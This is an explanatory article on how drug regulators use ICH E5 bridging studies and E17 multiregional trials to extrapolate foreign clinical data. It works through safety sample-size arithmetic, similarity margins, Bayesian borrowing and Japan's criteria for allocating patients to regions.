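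When the drug is sensitive and the populations differ, a pharmacodynamic study in the new region may be enough if medical practice is similar and the drug class is familiar. The study measures an effect that reflects how the drug works, such as the inhibition of an enzyme, rather than the final benefit to patients. ICH suggests measuring blood levels of the drug at the same time. If patients respond differently, researchers can then check whether they had different blood levels or responded differently to the same level.

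A controlled clinical trial is the most demanding requirement. According to ICH, a company will usually have to run one if there are doubts about the dose, if medical practice or the conduct of trials differs between the two regions, if the drug class is unfamiliar in the new region, or if the regulator has little or no experience of accepting controlled trials from the foreign region. The company may repeat a foreign trial, run a shorter one, or use a validated surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for a later benefit. The trial often randomly assigns patients to several fixed doses so that researchers can compare the dose-response curve with the foreign one.

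Under E5, a regulator that lacks experience with foreign trials may request a bridging study even for a drug that is insensitive to ethnic factors. That inexperience has nothing to do with how the drug acts in the body. The regulator may reasonably worry about how carefully hospitals in the foreign region run trials or record side effects, but inspecting those hospitals would address the worry more directly than a new trial in different ones. The rule can also keep a regulator inexperienced, because it gains no experience with foreign trials if it never relies on them.

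Early results can change which study the company needs. If pharmacodynamic data suggest that patients in the two regions respond differently, ICH generally expects a controlled trial with clinical endpoints. A difference in blood levels may require only a dose change. But if the body breaks the drug down in a substantially different way, a trial may also be necessary, presumably because patients could be exposed to different breakdown products.

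In most cases, ICH expects one successful bridging study to be enough. ICH later explained that the dose and the size of the effect can differ from those in the foreign studies, as long as the local study supports the same conclusions. If the foreign results apply to the general population in the new region, the company probably won't have to repeat adequate foreign studies in groups such as elderly people or patients with kidney disease. If the drug has several uses, the regulator decides case by case whether one bridging study covers them all.

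### What 300 patients can show about safety

A drug's benefit may carry over to a new region while doubts about its harms remain. According to ICH, a local safety study can measure the rates of fairly common side effects or detect serious ones "in the 1% range", for which it suggests about 300 patients.

If an adverse event affects 1% of patients who take a drug, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 patients taking it will have the event, because the chance that none will is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A trial that gives half its patients a placebo would have to enrol 600 to have 300 taking the drug.

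The same reasoning shows what a regulator can conclude if none of the patients has the event. Let *p* be the true risk and *n* the number treated. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a result of zero events would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The bound is therefore 1% with 300 patients and 3% with 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6, so zero events in 300 patients would rule out risks above about 1.5%.

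The rule assumes that researchers would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms, how many patients they studied and for how long. If doctors checked patients' livers only at the end of a trial, they could have missed damage that had already healed.

Even a careful study of 300 patients will usually miss rarer harms. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is 26%. If it does so in 1 in 10,000, the chance is 3%. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 patients at the first rate and 30,000 at the second.

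A study of 300 patients also cannot reliably show that a harm is more common at home than abroad. Suppose the risk abroad is known to be 1%. Researchers would expect three cases if the local risk were the same and six if it were double, but chance variation makes the ranges of likely counts overlap. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less, the regulator would need to see at least seven cases before concluding that the local risk was higher. If the risk were truly double, the study would find that many only 39% of the time. Three cases would be compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

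A harm that also occurs without the drug is even harder to recognise. If 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack during the study and the drug raises this to 2%, researchers need a control group to see the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 2,300 patients in each group.

The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) is the European edition of ICH's guideline E1, on how many patients a company should study for safety before approval. It covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening. The guideline recommends treating 300–600 patients for six months and 100 for a year, with about 1,500 patients expected in total, including those who take the drug briefly. According to the guideline, trials aren't expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Regulators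 therefore approve drugs without knowing much about their rarest harms even when all the trials are local, and it would be unreasonable to expect a small bridging study to supply that information.

In E5, ICH suggests several ways to collect local safety data. The company can make its efficacy bridging study large enough to measure common side effects, or run a small safety study first to check that serious harms aren't frequent. The company may need a separate safety study if the efficacy study is too small or too short, if the foreign trials included a worrying case of a serious side effect, or if the regulator suspects that doctors in the foreign region report side effects differently.

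### A blood-pressure drug, step by step

A hypothetical blood-pressure tablet shows how these steps fit together. A company has developed the tablet in country A and wants to sell it in country B. In its trials, 1,200 patients in A took the drug and others took a placebo. The company chose a daily dose of 75 mg. A single enzyme removes nearly all of the drug from the body, and weak versions of the enzyme are more common in B than in A. Doctors in both countries already use related drugs and treat high blood pressure in much the same way.

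B's regulator first checks whether the package is complete. The company has neither the comparison with a standard blood-pressure drug that the regulator requires nor blood-level data from a relevant population. To get the blood-level data, the company gives the tablet to 24 volunteers in B and finds blood levels 40% higher, on average, than in A.

The regulator then considers extrapolation. The drug depends on one enzyme with common genetic variants, the populations differ, and the volunteers' blood levels confirm that the difference affects at least pharmacokinetics. Neither of the situations in which ICH allows a company to skip a bridging study therefore applies. The regulator asks for a controlled trial because the higher blood levels raise doubts about the dose. Without those doubts, a pharmacodynamic study might have been enough, since medical practice is similar and the drug class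 is familiar.

The company can now meet both demands with one trial. It recruits 400 patients in B and assigns 100 each to 25 mg, 50 mg and 75 mg of the new drug and to the standard drug. The comparison with the standard drug completes the package, and the three doses provide a local dose-response curve. In the trial, 50 mg lowers blood pressure about as much as 75 mg did in A. Blood levels also support a lower dose, since 50 mg in B produces roughly the level that 70 mg would produce in A. Under E5, the regulator can extrapolate the foreign results with a lower dose if data like these justify it.

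Safety is harder to settle. None of the 300 patients who took the new drug in B had a serious side effect, so the upper bound on the risk is about 1% for the three doses together. But only 100 patients took 50 mg, the dose the company will sell, and the bound for that dose is 3%.

In A, one of the 1,200 treated patients had liver failure. If the risk in B is also 1 in 1,200, the chance of seeing a case among 300 patients was only 22%. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would have to treat about 3,600 patients in B. The regulator could demand such a study, but it would be asking for three times as many treated patients as in the original trials. It could instead rely on the foreign data and monitor patients' livers once the drug is on sale.

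### How much E5 leaves to judgement

Another regulator could also follow E5 and conclude that the same 40% rise in blood levels didn't matter. Having no doubt about the dose, it could ask for a short pharmacodynamic study instead of a 400-patient trial.

ICH acknowledges that choosing the type of bridging study is "ultimately a matter of judgement". E5 sets no numerical threshold for how similar two populations, two blood levels or two dose-response curves must be. Its conditions use words such as "generally similar", "sufficient" and "familiar", which regulators can interpret strictly or loosely.

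Some of the conditions also overlap. ICH says that a company may be able to extrapolate without a bridging study when a drug is insensitive and medical practice is similar in both regions, but that a controlled trial will usually be necessary when the drug class is unfamiliar. If practice is similar, an insensitive drug that is the first of its class meets both conditions, and E5 doesn't specify which takes priority.

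In 2003, ICH answered a question from the viewpoint of a company whose regulator wanted a further study of safety and efficacy, even though the drug was insensitive to ethnic factors and medical practice did not differ significantly between the regions. ICH replied that the request did not conflict with E5. It expects regulators to request only the data they need to judge whether foreign results can be extrapolated, but the regulator decides how much that is. The company also has to convince the regulator that the foreign data apply, so when nobody knows whether a factor matters, the company is likely to have to run another study.

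Because E5 sets no thresholds, policy can influence what looks like a scientific decision. *Ethnic Differences, Regulatory Policies, and COVID-19*, published in DIA Global Forum, argues that when the science on ethnic difference is uncertain, the decision depends more on a regulator's general drug development policies. A regulator may waive a bridging study to avoid delaying a promising drug or to cooperate more closely with other countries. This is one author's opinion, but evidence from China is consistent with it.

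*Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China* (Tang and Yang, 2026) classifies 279 foreign drugs that China approved between 2018 and 2025. The regulator accepted 94 on foreign data alone. Another 103 relied on international trials that included China, 23 on a bridging study, and 59 on additional trials in China. Of the 94 drugs with no domestic trial, 54 were for rare diseases and 39 were on official lists of urgently needed foreign drugs, though some may be in both groups.

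E5 doesn't include urgency or rarity among its conditions for skipping a bridging study. Tang and Yang conclude that China made exceptions for drugs that met urgent needs rather than relaxing its standards generally. That can be a good policy, because trials in rare diseases are slow and patients without another treatment lose the most from a delay. But it means that when a drug was approved without a bridging study, the regulator didn't necessarily find it insensitive to ethnic factors. The count also leaves out drugs that were never approved, including any that companies abandoned because local trials were required.

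Experts can disagree over similar evidence, as Japanese decisions about a different kind of study show. Japan generally expects a small phase I study, the first test of safety and blood levels in volunteers, before Japanese patients join an international trial. *Surveys/Research Exploring Japanese Phase I Studies in Global Drug Development* reports that nine drug companies asked to skip this study for 22 drugs, and that the regulator refused for nine of them. In eight of those refusals, foreign volunteers had tolerated the drug acceptably and the companies expected similar blood levels in Japanese people, but the regulator considered the data insufficient to establish safety. The companies supplied this information and would benefit from more waivers, so we can't tell from their account alone who was right.

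Taiwan's experience is strong evidence that a regulator can use its judgement under E5 to avoid most local repeats. In 2001, Taiwan introduced a formal review, based on E5, to decide whether each drug needed a bridging study. *Ten-year Experience of the Evaluation of Ethnic Sensitivity Data* reports that the regulator waived the study for 73.8% of 366 drugs, or about 270. The evidence that it chose the right drugs is weaker, since nobody knows what the waived studies would have found.

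ICH had a good reason not to set one threshold for all drugs. A 25% limit on differences in blood level, for example, would force companies to study many harmless differences in drugs with flat dose-response curves and could miss dangerous ones in drugs with steep curves. But a regulator could set a limit for each drug before seeing the local results and explain its choice. For the invented tablet, B's regulator could have announced how large a difference in blood levels would make it doubt the 75 mg dose. The company would then have known what it had to show, and outsiders could have checked whether the regulator treated similar drugs alike.

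## How a bridging study is designed and judged

A bridging study is worth running only if some possible result would change the regulator's decision. The company therefore needs a measurement that could show the difference the regulator fears, enough participants to detect it, and an agreed criterion for success. ICH gives much advice on the measurement but very little on the criterion.

### What each design can find

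The smallest design is a pharmacokinetic comparison, in which researchers give the drug to volunteers in the new region and compare their blood levels with those of volunteers abroad. ICH accepts this as a bridging study when the regulator needs no local efficacy data. If blood levels vary by about 30% from person to person, 24 volunteers in each region are enough to estimate the ratio of the two regions' averages to within about 15%, with 90% confidence. With 8 in each region, the margin is about 30%.

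Blood levels alone don't show how people respond to a drug. Exposure to ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, was about 40% higher in Asian volunteers than in others, so a regulator that looked only at blood levels might have cut the dose by more than a quarter. But the same dose had largely the same effect on the body in both groups, according to *Surveys/Research Exploring Japanese Phase I Studies in Global Drug Development*, the industry study by Hirano and colleagues. Japan approved the same dose as other countries.

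A pharmacodynamic study can settle that kind of doubt because it measures the drug's effect on the body, often within days. However, the measured effect may not predict the benefit patients want. ICH suggests that such data may be enough for approval if the drug class is familiar and the measured effect is closely linked to the clinical one. Antidepressants have no laboratory measurement closely linked to their clinical effect, so researchers have to follow patients' symptoms for weeks.

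A dose-response trial is the best design for finding out whether the new region needs a different dose. ICH suggests that a company can first run a short pharmacodynamic study to choose the doses. But each dose group in the trial is small, so researchers learn little about rare harms or small differences between neighbouring doses.

A company can also repeat the pivotal trial, the main trial behind the foreign approval. This tests the final benefit directly, under local medical practice, but it is the duplication that ICH wrote E5 to reduce. A smaller copy costs less but can fail by chance. If the effect in the foreign trial was four times its standard error and the local copy has a quarter as many patients, the standard error doubles and the expected effect is two standard errors. Even if the drug worked identically in both regions, the copy would fail to reach significance at the usual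 5% level about 48% of the time.

### ICH's four readings of a result

ICH gives general guidance on what follows from a bridging study:

- If dose-response, safety and efficacy are similar in the new region, the foreign data apply there.
- If a different dose produces much the same safety and efficacy as abroad, the foreign data will often apply with an adjusted dose. The company has to justify the adjustment, for example with blood-level data.
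- If the study is too small to confirm the pattern of side effects, the company may have to collect more safety data.
- If the study fails to verify safety and efficacy, the company needs more clinical data, for example from confirmatory trials.

One study can fit two of these descriptions. For the invented blood-pressure tablet, the regulator could extrapolate the benefit at a lower dose and still lack safety data.

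A bridging study can fail by showing that the drug works poorly in the new region, or by being too small to show anything. ICH prescribes more clinical data in both cases, but a regulator should worry much more about the first.

ICH doesn't define "similar" either. Statisticians have proposed several definitions, and the same local result can pass under one and fail under another. Hsiao, Hsu and colleagues (2007), in *Use of Prior Information for Bayesian Evaluation of Bridging Studies*, provide a useful set of hypothetical data, which they adapted from their experience of reviewing such studies. Three foreign trials with 918 patients in total found that a drug lowered blood pressure by 13.9 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) more than a placebo. The new region then runs a bridging study, with three alternative results:

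- a weak result of 0.9 mmHg, from 129 patients
- a strong result of 13 mmHg, from 129 patients
- a middling result of 7 mmHg, from only 47 patients.

### The probability that a result would repeat

In 2002 the statisticians Jun Shao and Shein-Chung Chow proposed calculating how likely a second trial would be to succeed if it repeated the first. Liu and Chow (2022), in *A Proposal for Post Hoc Subgroup Analysis in Support of Regulatory Submission*, restate the method. Let T be the effect in the first trial divided by its standard error. For large trials,

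reproducibility probability = Φ(|T| − 1.96) + Φ(−|T| − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and 1.96 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The second term is usually negligible. A trial that only just reached significance has a T of 1.96 and a 50% chance of repeating its success. If T is 4, the chance is 98%.

These figures are too optimistic, because the formula treats the measured effect as the true one. Trials are more likely to reach significance when chance inflates the measured effect, so significant trials tend to overestimate it. UroToday's *Reproducibility of statistically significant phase III oncology trials* describes a model of 632 cancer trials that allows for this. The model's average chance of replication is about 43% for trials with a P value of 0.05, 60% at 0.01 and 77% at 0.001, compared with 50%, 73% and 91% from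 the simple formula. Liu and Chow also describe more cautious versions of the calculation. For a T of 4 and 50 patients per group, averaging over the uncertainty in the effect gives a 92% chance of replication, and using a lower confidence bound gives 49%.

The generalisability probability extends the idea to a different population. Researchers replace T with ΔT, where

Δ = (1 + ε/μ) ÷ C

μ is the effect in the original population, ε is the change in the effect in the new population, and C is the new population's standard deviation divided by the original's. If the effect is 20% smaller and patients vary 10% more, Δ is 0.8 ÷ 1.1, or 0.73. A T of 4 then becomes 2.9, and the chance of success falls from 98% to 83%.

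A regulator can do this calculation before any local trial takes place and use it to help decide whether to ask for one. Because Δ is unknown, Liu and Chow recommend trying several values.

The method is also a poor test of similarity when the foreign trials are very large. Liu and Chow propose a threshold of 80% for generalising a result from one subgroup of a trial to the others. In the blood-pressure example, T is about 18, so the drug would meet that threshold with a Δ of only 0.15. If patients varied equally in both regions, the local effect could be as small as 2 mmHg. A repeat of all the foreign trials would probably detect an effect of that size, but few doctors would call it similar to 13.9 mmHg.

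### A limit on the difference

*Sample Size Requirements for Evaluation of Bridging Evidence* (Liu, Hsueh and Chen, 2002) compares the local and foreign effects directly. The regulator chooses a margin, δ, which is the largest difference between the two effects that it would accept. Researchers then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and conclude that the effects are similar only if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ.

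Liu and colleagues use a margin of 5.5 mmHg. With the weak local result, the local effect falls short of the foreign one by 13.0 mmHg, and the interval for that shortfall runs from 9.6 to 16.4, so the drug clearly fails. With the strong result, the interval runs from −2.5 to 4.3, and the drug passes. With the middling result, the interval runs from 0.5 to 13.3, and the drug fails even though the local effect could be nearly as large as the foreign one.

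A regulator that is concerned only that the effect may be weaker can use a one-sided version, a non-inferiority test, which needs fewer patients. But an unexpectedly strong effect can also be a problem. A drug that lowers blood pressure far more than it did abroad may make patients faint, and it would still pass a one-sided test.

The choice of margin largely determines the cost. Suppose half the patients in every trial receive a placebo, and σ is the standard deviation of individual responses. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating similarity when the two effects are truly equal, the number of local patients, *n*, and of foreign patients, *N*, must satisfy:

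4σ²/*n* + 4σ²/*N* = δ²/8.56

For a drug whose effect equals one standard deviation, with 1,000 foreign patients, the bridging study needs about 160 patients if the margin is half the foreign effect, 616 if it is 30%, and 5,964 if it is 20%. With only 400 foreign patients, no local study, however large, could meet the 20% margin, because the foreign effect is too uncertain. Liu and colleagues call even the margin of half the effect "rather liberal", but a much stricter one would defeat the purpose of bridging.

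The test also compares patients from separate trials, so it cannot distinguish differences in how researchers ran the trials from differences between the populations. Liu and colleagues therefore advise keeping the local study's design and conduct as close as possible to those of the foreign trials.

### How much weight to give the foreign data

Bayesian methods combine the foreign and local results. Researchers begin with a prior, which expresses how plausible each possible local effect is before the local study, and update it with the local data. Hsiao and colleagues build the prior from two parts:

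prior = γ × (flat prior) + (1 − γ) × (prior from the foreign trials)

The flat prior treats all effects as equally plausible. The foreign data count in full when γ is 0 and not at all when γ is 1. The regulator accepts the drug if the updated probability that it beats a placebo locally exceeds a chosen level, which should generally be at least 80%.

With γ at 0, even the weak result passes easily. The foreign estimate is much more precise than the local one, so the combined estimate is 12.1 mmHg, although the benefit in local patients was only 0.9 mmHg. The probability of a benefit is practically 100%, and the local study that the regulator asked for has almost no effect on the decision.

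| Local result | Probability of a benefit, local data only (γ = 1) | With γ = 0.1 | With foreign data in full (γ = 0) | Margin of 5.5 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 mmHg, 129 patients | 68% | 68% | about 100% | Fails |
| 13 mmHg, 129 patients | over 99% | over 99% | about 100% | Passes |
| 7 mmHg, 47 patients | 97% | 97% | about 100% | Fails |

Even a γ of 0.1 stops the weak result from passing, because the local and foreign results conflict so strongly that the calculation shifts nearly all the weight to the flat prior. The middling result still passes, which is the main disagreement with the margin test. An effect of 7 mmHg is only about half the foreign effect, though Hsiao and colleagues describe it as similar in magnitude. Hsu makes the general objection in *A Bayesian Consistency Approach to Evaluation of Bridging Studies* that a drug can have a positive effect in two regions without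 having a similar one.

Giving the foreign data little weight protects against a weak result but can make the bridging study larger than the original trial. In one of Hsiao and colleagues' calculations, the foreign effect is 2.8 times its standard error, and the company plans for a local result at the bottom of the foreign trial's 95% confidence interval. If the foreign trial had 200 patients per group and the regulator wants a 90% probability of benefit, the company would need fewer than two local patients per group with the foreign data at full weight, 258 with γ at 0.1, and 436 with no foreign data.

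Many of these patients are needed because the plan is pessimistic. If the local effect were the same as the foreign one, about 41 patients per group would be enough without any foreign data. The number also depends on the level of proof required. If the regulator accepts an 80% probability of benefit, the pessimistic plan requires 40 patients per group with γ at 0.1 and 188 with no foreign data.

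Researchers can also discount the foreign data by a fixed amount. In a method called the power prior, they raise the likelihood of the foreign data (how well each possible effect explains the results) to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.1 makes the 918 foreign patients count as about 92. Even with this discount, the weak result in the blood-pressure example would pass, with a combined estimate of 6.0 mmHg and a probability of benefit above 99.9%. At a power of 0.01, when the foreign patients count as nine, the probability would still be 81%.

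*Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) identifies 184 Bayesian methods for this kind of problem. Of these, 164 weight the foreign data by how closely they agree with the local data, and 20 use a fixed weight. Adjusting the weight is safer, but a small local study can agree with the foreign result by chance. Wang and colleagues warn that an unusual local dataset can favour borrowing from foreign data that happen to resemble it.

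Borrowing foreign results can make a bridging study more likely to pass a drug that has no local effect. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) describes a real bridging study with a planned sample size of 150 and a requirement of at least a 95% probability of benefit. The evidence supported a weight of 0.5 or more on the global trial, but the planners chose 0.3 to hold the false-positive rate at 20%. Without borrowing, the same requirement would produce a false-positive rate of about 5%, so borrowing would make an ineffective drug up to four times as likely to pass.

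That risk may be acceptable if there are good reasons to expect similar effects. *Using Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing to Maximize the Use of Existing Data* describes a study in China whose designers gave several reasons for using a global trial. The disease and its treatment were similar in Chinese and other patients, the same drug had shown a similar balance of risks and benefits in both groups for another condition, and the two studies had the same entry criteria and primary endpoint. Hsiao and colleagues want the new region's regulator to choose the weight. The regulator should do this before seeing the local result, so that it can't pick the weight that gives the answer it prefers.

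### What local studies have changed

Hirano and colleagues (2021) questioned whether Japan's small phase I studies are always necessary, and compared approved doses and blood levels for 74 drugs. Of the five drugs whose blood levels differed, four have a different approved dose in Japan.

| Drug and use | Exposure in Japanese volunteers relative to others | Dose in Japan | Dose elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
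| Simeprevir, hepatitis C | 1.6 times | 100 mg daily | 150 mg daily |
| Rivaroxaban, blood clots | 1.4–1.5 times | 15 mg daily | 20 mg daily |
| Ibandronate, osteoporosis | 1.5 times | 100 mg monthly | 150 mg monthly |
| Eltrombopag, low platelet count | 1.9 times | 12.5 mg daily at first | 50 mg daily at first |
| Ticagrelor, blood clots | 1.4 times (Asian volunteers) | 90 mg twice daily | 90 mg twice daily |

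The data from Hirano and colleagues only partly support their argument that safety signals influenced the doses more than blood levels did. For simeprevir, rivaroxaban and ibandronate, the Japanese dose is close to the one that would equalise blood levels, and the company developing rivaroxaban chose 15 mg for its Japanese trial for that reason. Eltrombopag fits their argument better, because the Japanese starting dose is a quarter of the foreign one, although exposure was less than twice as high. Platelet counts had also risen in the Japanese volunteers.

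The study can't show how many doses would have been different without phase I studies, because later trials in Japan also influenced the doses of all five drugs.

Hirano and colleagues make a strong case about safety. Phase I studies typically have six to eight volunteers per dose, and a harm that affects 1% of people has only an 8% chance of appearing among eight volunteers. Their case is weaker for blood levels of the drug, which small studies measure well. They propose measuring these levels in Japanese patients during an international phase II trial, with close monitoring. That would avoid a separate study, but the first Japanese patients might have nearly twice the intended exposure.

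Approvals of children's medicines show how Japan's regulator judges similarity. *Clinical data required for the approval of pediatric pharmaceuticals in Japan* (Haigo, Matsuda and Shikano, 2025) analysed 171 children's products approved in Japan between April 2019 and February 2024. The regulator's reports discussed extrapolation from children outside Japan for 93 of them. For 43 of the 93, blood-level data were compared visually, and for 30 the reports relied on predictions from a statistical model. Only 10 reports discussed whether the relation between blood level and effect was similar.

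Trials in children are difficult, so the regulator may be stricter about medicines for adults. It also asked companies to monitor every patient after launch for 42 of the 171 products, 30 of which had no confirmatory trial in children before approval. Monitoring can reveal harms that a small study misses, but only after patients have taken the drug.

Regulators elsewhere in East Asia have often assessed new drugs without a bridging study. Taiwan has required a bridging evaluation for new foreign drugs since 2004, according to Hsu, but nearly three in four of the drugs in *Ten-year Experience of the Evaluation of Ethnic Sensitivity Data* received a waiver. Jeon and colleagues found dose differences for Korea, but it is unclear from those differences how many doses came from bridging studies.

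Of the foreign drugs that Tang and Yang counted in China, far more relied on international trials that included China than on bridging studies. Companies usually start a bridging study after a drug is approved abroad, whereas an international trial can include local patients from the start.

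## How one trial is spread over several regions

In a multiregional trial, a company recruits patients in several regions at the same time under one protocol, the document that sets out how to run the trial. A region can be a geographical area, a single country, or a group of countries that share rules for approving drugs, such as the European Union.

Under ICH's E17 guideline, the company plans the trial on the assumption that the drug's effect applies to the whole target population, particularly in the participating regions. It divides the patients between regions so that researchers can examine how far this assumption holds. The main result is the average effect across all regions, so the trial needs enough patients to measure that average, but not enough to prove the effect separately in each country.

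ICH wants companies to check this assumption by looking for important intrinsic and extrinsic factors in early trials and recording those factors in the main trial. If a company expects a major difference in one region, it can leave that region out and study it separately under E5. A single-region trial may also be better for a disease that is common only in that region.

The idea is older than E17. *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials* traces it to the eleventh answer in ICH's questions and answers on E5. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare issued its own principles in 2007, when new drugs were reaching Japan several years late and the delay was growing. The ministry wanted Japanese patients to join international trials early, so that companies could develop drugs for Japan and other countries at the same time.

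Companies continued to develop most new drugs for Japan separately. Of the 1,235 new drugs approved there between April 2007 and March 2018, 1,019 were developed through trials in Japan alone, 189 through multiregional trials and only 27 through bridging, according to *Points to Consider for Implementation of the ICH E17 Guideline* (Asano, Aoi and colleagues, 2021).

### One protocol for every region

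ICH wants a primary endpoint that every regulator concerned accepts. Otherwise, the same trial could succeed in one country and fail in another. If regulators have good reasons to disagree, the company still writes one protocol, with a section for each regulator's endpoint. Separate endpoints seem to be rare. Asano and colleagues examined 167 multiregional trials in detail and found different primary endpoints for different regulators in only one, a trial of the epilepsy drug perampanel.

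Death is the same endpoint in every country, but other endpoints depend on local habits. Doctors in one country may admit patients whom doctors elsewhere would send home, so a trial that counts hospital admissions partly measures those habits. ICH has similar concerns about scales for pain and quality of life, and advises companies to check before the trial that the scales work in every region. Patients in some cultures may also report certain side effects more readily than patients in others.

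Doses should in principle be the same everywhere, unless earlier trials show a clear difference in how a population responds. Asano and colleagues found that 165 of the 167 trials used one dosing regimen for all populations. In one of the two exceptions, the regimens differed only on the first day, when Japanese patients took one dose of the drug eliglustat instead of two.

A common dose makes the results easier to compare, but the trial can't then show whether another dose would suit one region better. The ministry therefore recommends including Japanese patients in the earlier dose-finding trials, but companies often didn't do this. According to Asano and colleagues, dose-finding studies with Japanese participants came before 56 of the 167 trials, and 82 took their dose from studies of other populations.

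The control group should also receive the same treatment everywhere, at the same dose and preferably from the same supplier. If the comparison drug isn't approved in some participating countries, the company has to justify using it. ICH also recommends training staff in each region before the trial starts there, and either using a central laboratory or checking that different laboratories produce matching results. If experts have to decide whether a reported event counts as, say, a heart attack, one committee should do so for all regions.

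These measures remove false differences between regions, but they can also hide real ones. Suppose every hospital in a trial tests patients' blood weekly. Doctors will catch some side effects early that ordinary clinics in one of the countries would miss, so the drug will look equally safe everywhere. ICH briefly advises companies to consider whether reducing regional variation makes the results less applicable outside the trial.

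### Dividing the patients

ICH describes five ways of allocating patients to regions and a drawback of each.

| Approach | Number of patients in a region | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Reflects the region's size and how common the disease is there | Some regions may have few or no patients, while others dominate the result |
| Equal | The same in every region | Recruitment may be very slow |
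| Preservation of effect | Enough to show a chosen share of the overall effect | Impractical if many regions require it |
| Local significance | Enough for a significant result in that region alone | The trial may become too large to run |
| Fixed minimum | At least a chosen number | The number may have no scientific basis |

ICH recommends a balance between proportional and equal allocation. To see why, suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients to have a 90% chance of a significant overall result (90% power) if the drug works as well as the planners expect. Regions A, B and C can recruit 70, 25 and 5 patients a month.

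With proportional allocation, recruitment takes 10 months, but C has only 50 patients. Even if the drug works equally well everywhere, there is a 23% chance that C's patients will appear to do worse on the drug than on the placebo. Equal allocation reduces that chance to 3%, but recruiting C's 333 patients would take 67 months. If the company allocates 150 patients to C, the chance is 10% and recruitment takes 30 months. Whether the extra 20 months are worthwhile depends on how much the company and C's regulator already know about the drug.

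Requiring a significant result in each region can make a trial much larger. If each of five regions needed its own 90% power, the trial would have to be five times as large, in effect five separate trials. A fixed minimum for a region is simpler. In *Basic Considerations for Data Pooling Strategy in Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCTs)*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of reserving 10–20% of places for Chinese patients, but they consider such a rule too subjective. ICH accepts a minimum that has a scientific justification, such as the number needed for a reasonably precise summary of the region's results. It also allows one region to dominate enrolment when a disease is rare or an outbreak is concentrated there.

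### Japan's two criteria

Japan's 2007 guidance contains two widely used criteria for deciding how many local patients a trial needs. The ministry said no method was generally established and offered both as examples for placebo-controlled trials.

Under the first method, the company enrols enough Japanese patients to have at least an 80% chance that the effect in Japan will exceed a fraction π of the overall effect. The ministry recommends a π of 0.5 or more.

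The required share of Japanese patients, *f*, follows from a short calculation. Assume that the true effect is the same everywhere and that π is 0.5. In a trial with 90% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect is 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 times the standard error of the overall estimate. If SE is that standard error, the Japanese estimate has a variance of SE²/*f*, because it comes from only a fraction *f* of the patients. The two estimates tend to be high or low together, since the Japanese patients are also part of the overall result, and their covariance is SE². The Japanese estimate minus half the overall estimate therefore has a mean of 0.5 × 3.24 × SE and a variance of (1/*f* − 0.75) × SE², so

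probability of passing = Φ(0.5 × 3.24 ÷ √(1/*f* − 0.75))

where Φ has the same meaning as in the reproducibility probability. The probability is 80% when the expression in brackets equals 0.84. This gives 1/*f* = 4.46, or a Japanese share of 22%. For a trial with 80% power, 2.80 replaces 3.24 and the share rises to 28%. The number of Japanese patients hardly changes, because a trial with less power is smaller. If 90% power takes 1,000 patients, about 224 must be Japanese, while 80% power takes 747 patients, of whom about 212 must be Japanese.

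The ministry's reference figure for a region's share of the patients is about 20%. Qing, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Regional consistency evaluation and sample size calculation under two MRCTs*, count only trials that succeed overall, and their formula also gives about 20% for a trial with 90% power. They extend the criterion to regions that join two trials of the same drug, and in one example 14% of the patients in each trial is enough.

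The criterion is fairly lenient. With the minimum share of Japanese patients, a drug that works as planned elsewhere but does nothing in Japan still passes about 26% of the time. A drug that works equally well in Japan fails one time in five. Raising π quickly makes the required share of Japanese patients impractical. If the Japanese effect had to exceed three-quarters of the overall effect, 54% of the patients would have to be Japanese.

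ICH points out that it also becomes impractical when many regulators adopt it. Four regions with 22% each use 88% of the patients, which leaves too few for a fifth. With ten equal regions, the trial would need about 2.5 times as many patients for each region to have an 80% chance of passing. Even with three regions at 22% each and a drug that works equally well in all of them, at least one region fails about half the time.

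Japan's second criterion is that the trial should have at least an 80% chance, again, of showing a positive effect in every region. For a trial with three regions and 90% power, the ministry suggests that at least about 15% of the patients be Japanese. If the other two regions share the remaining patients equally, all three results will be positive about 86% of the time.

This criterion requires fewer local patients because it is a weaker test. If the drug did nothing in Japan, the Japanese result would still be positive half the time. The ministry warns that a small Japanese group may not allow an adequate comparison between regions.

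More regions make the second criterion harder to meet. Qing and colleagues calculated the highest achievable probability that a successful trial would meet it, assuming 80% power and a one-sided 5% significance level. This falls from 98% with two regions to 90% with three and 77% with four, so a company with four regions couldn't reach an 80% probability however it divided the patients. The usual approximation can also be too optimistic when the outcome is whether each patient responds. In two three-region examples of this kind, the minimum share of patients needed in one region was 10% by the approximation but 14–15% by exact calculation.

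### Pooling similar regions

A company can need fewer patients from each country if it treats several countries as one. ICH calls this a pooled region, which combines whole countries whose patients and circumstances are similar in ways relevant to the drug. Its example is Canada and the United States, which have similar medical practices. ICH also describes pooled subpopulations, which combine similar people from different regions, such as Hispanic people in North and South America or everyone with a certain gene variant.

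Suppose Japan, China and South Korea contribute 8%, 10% and 6% of the patients in a trial with 90% power. If the drug works equally well everywhere, each country on its own has only a 66–70% chance of meeting Japan's first criterion. Pooling them as East Asia, with 24% of the patients, raises the chance to 81%.

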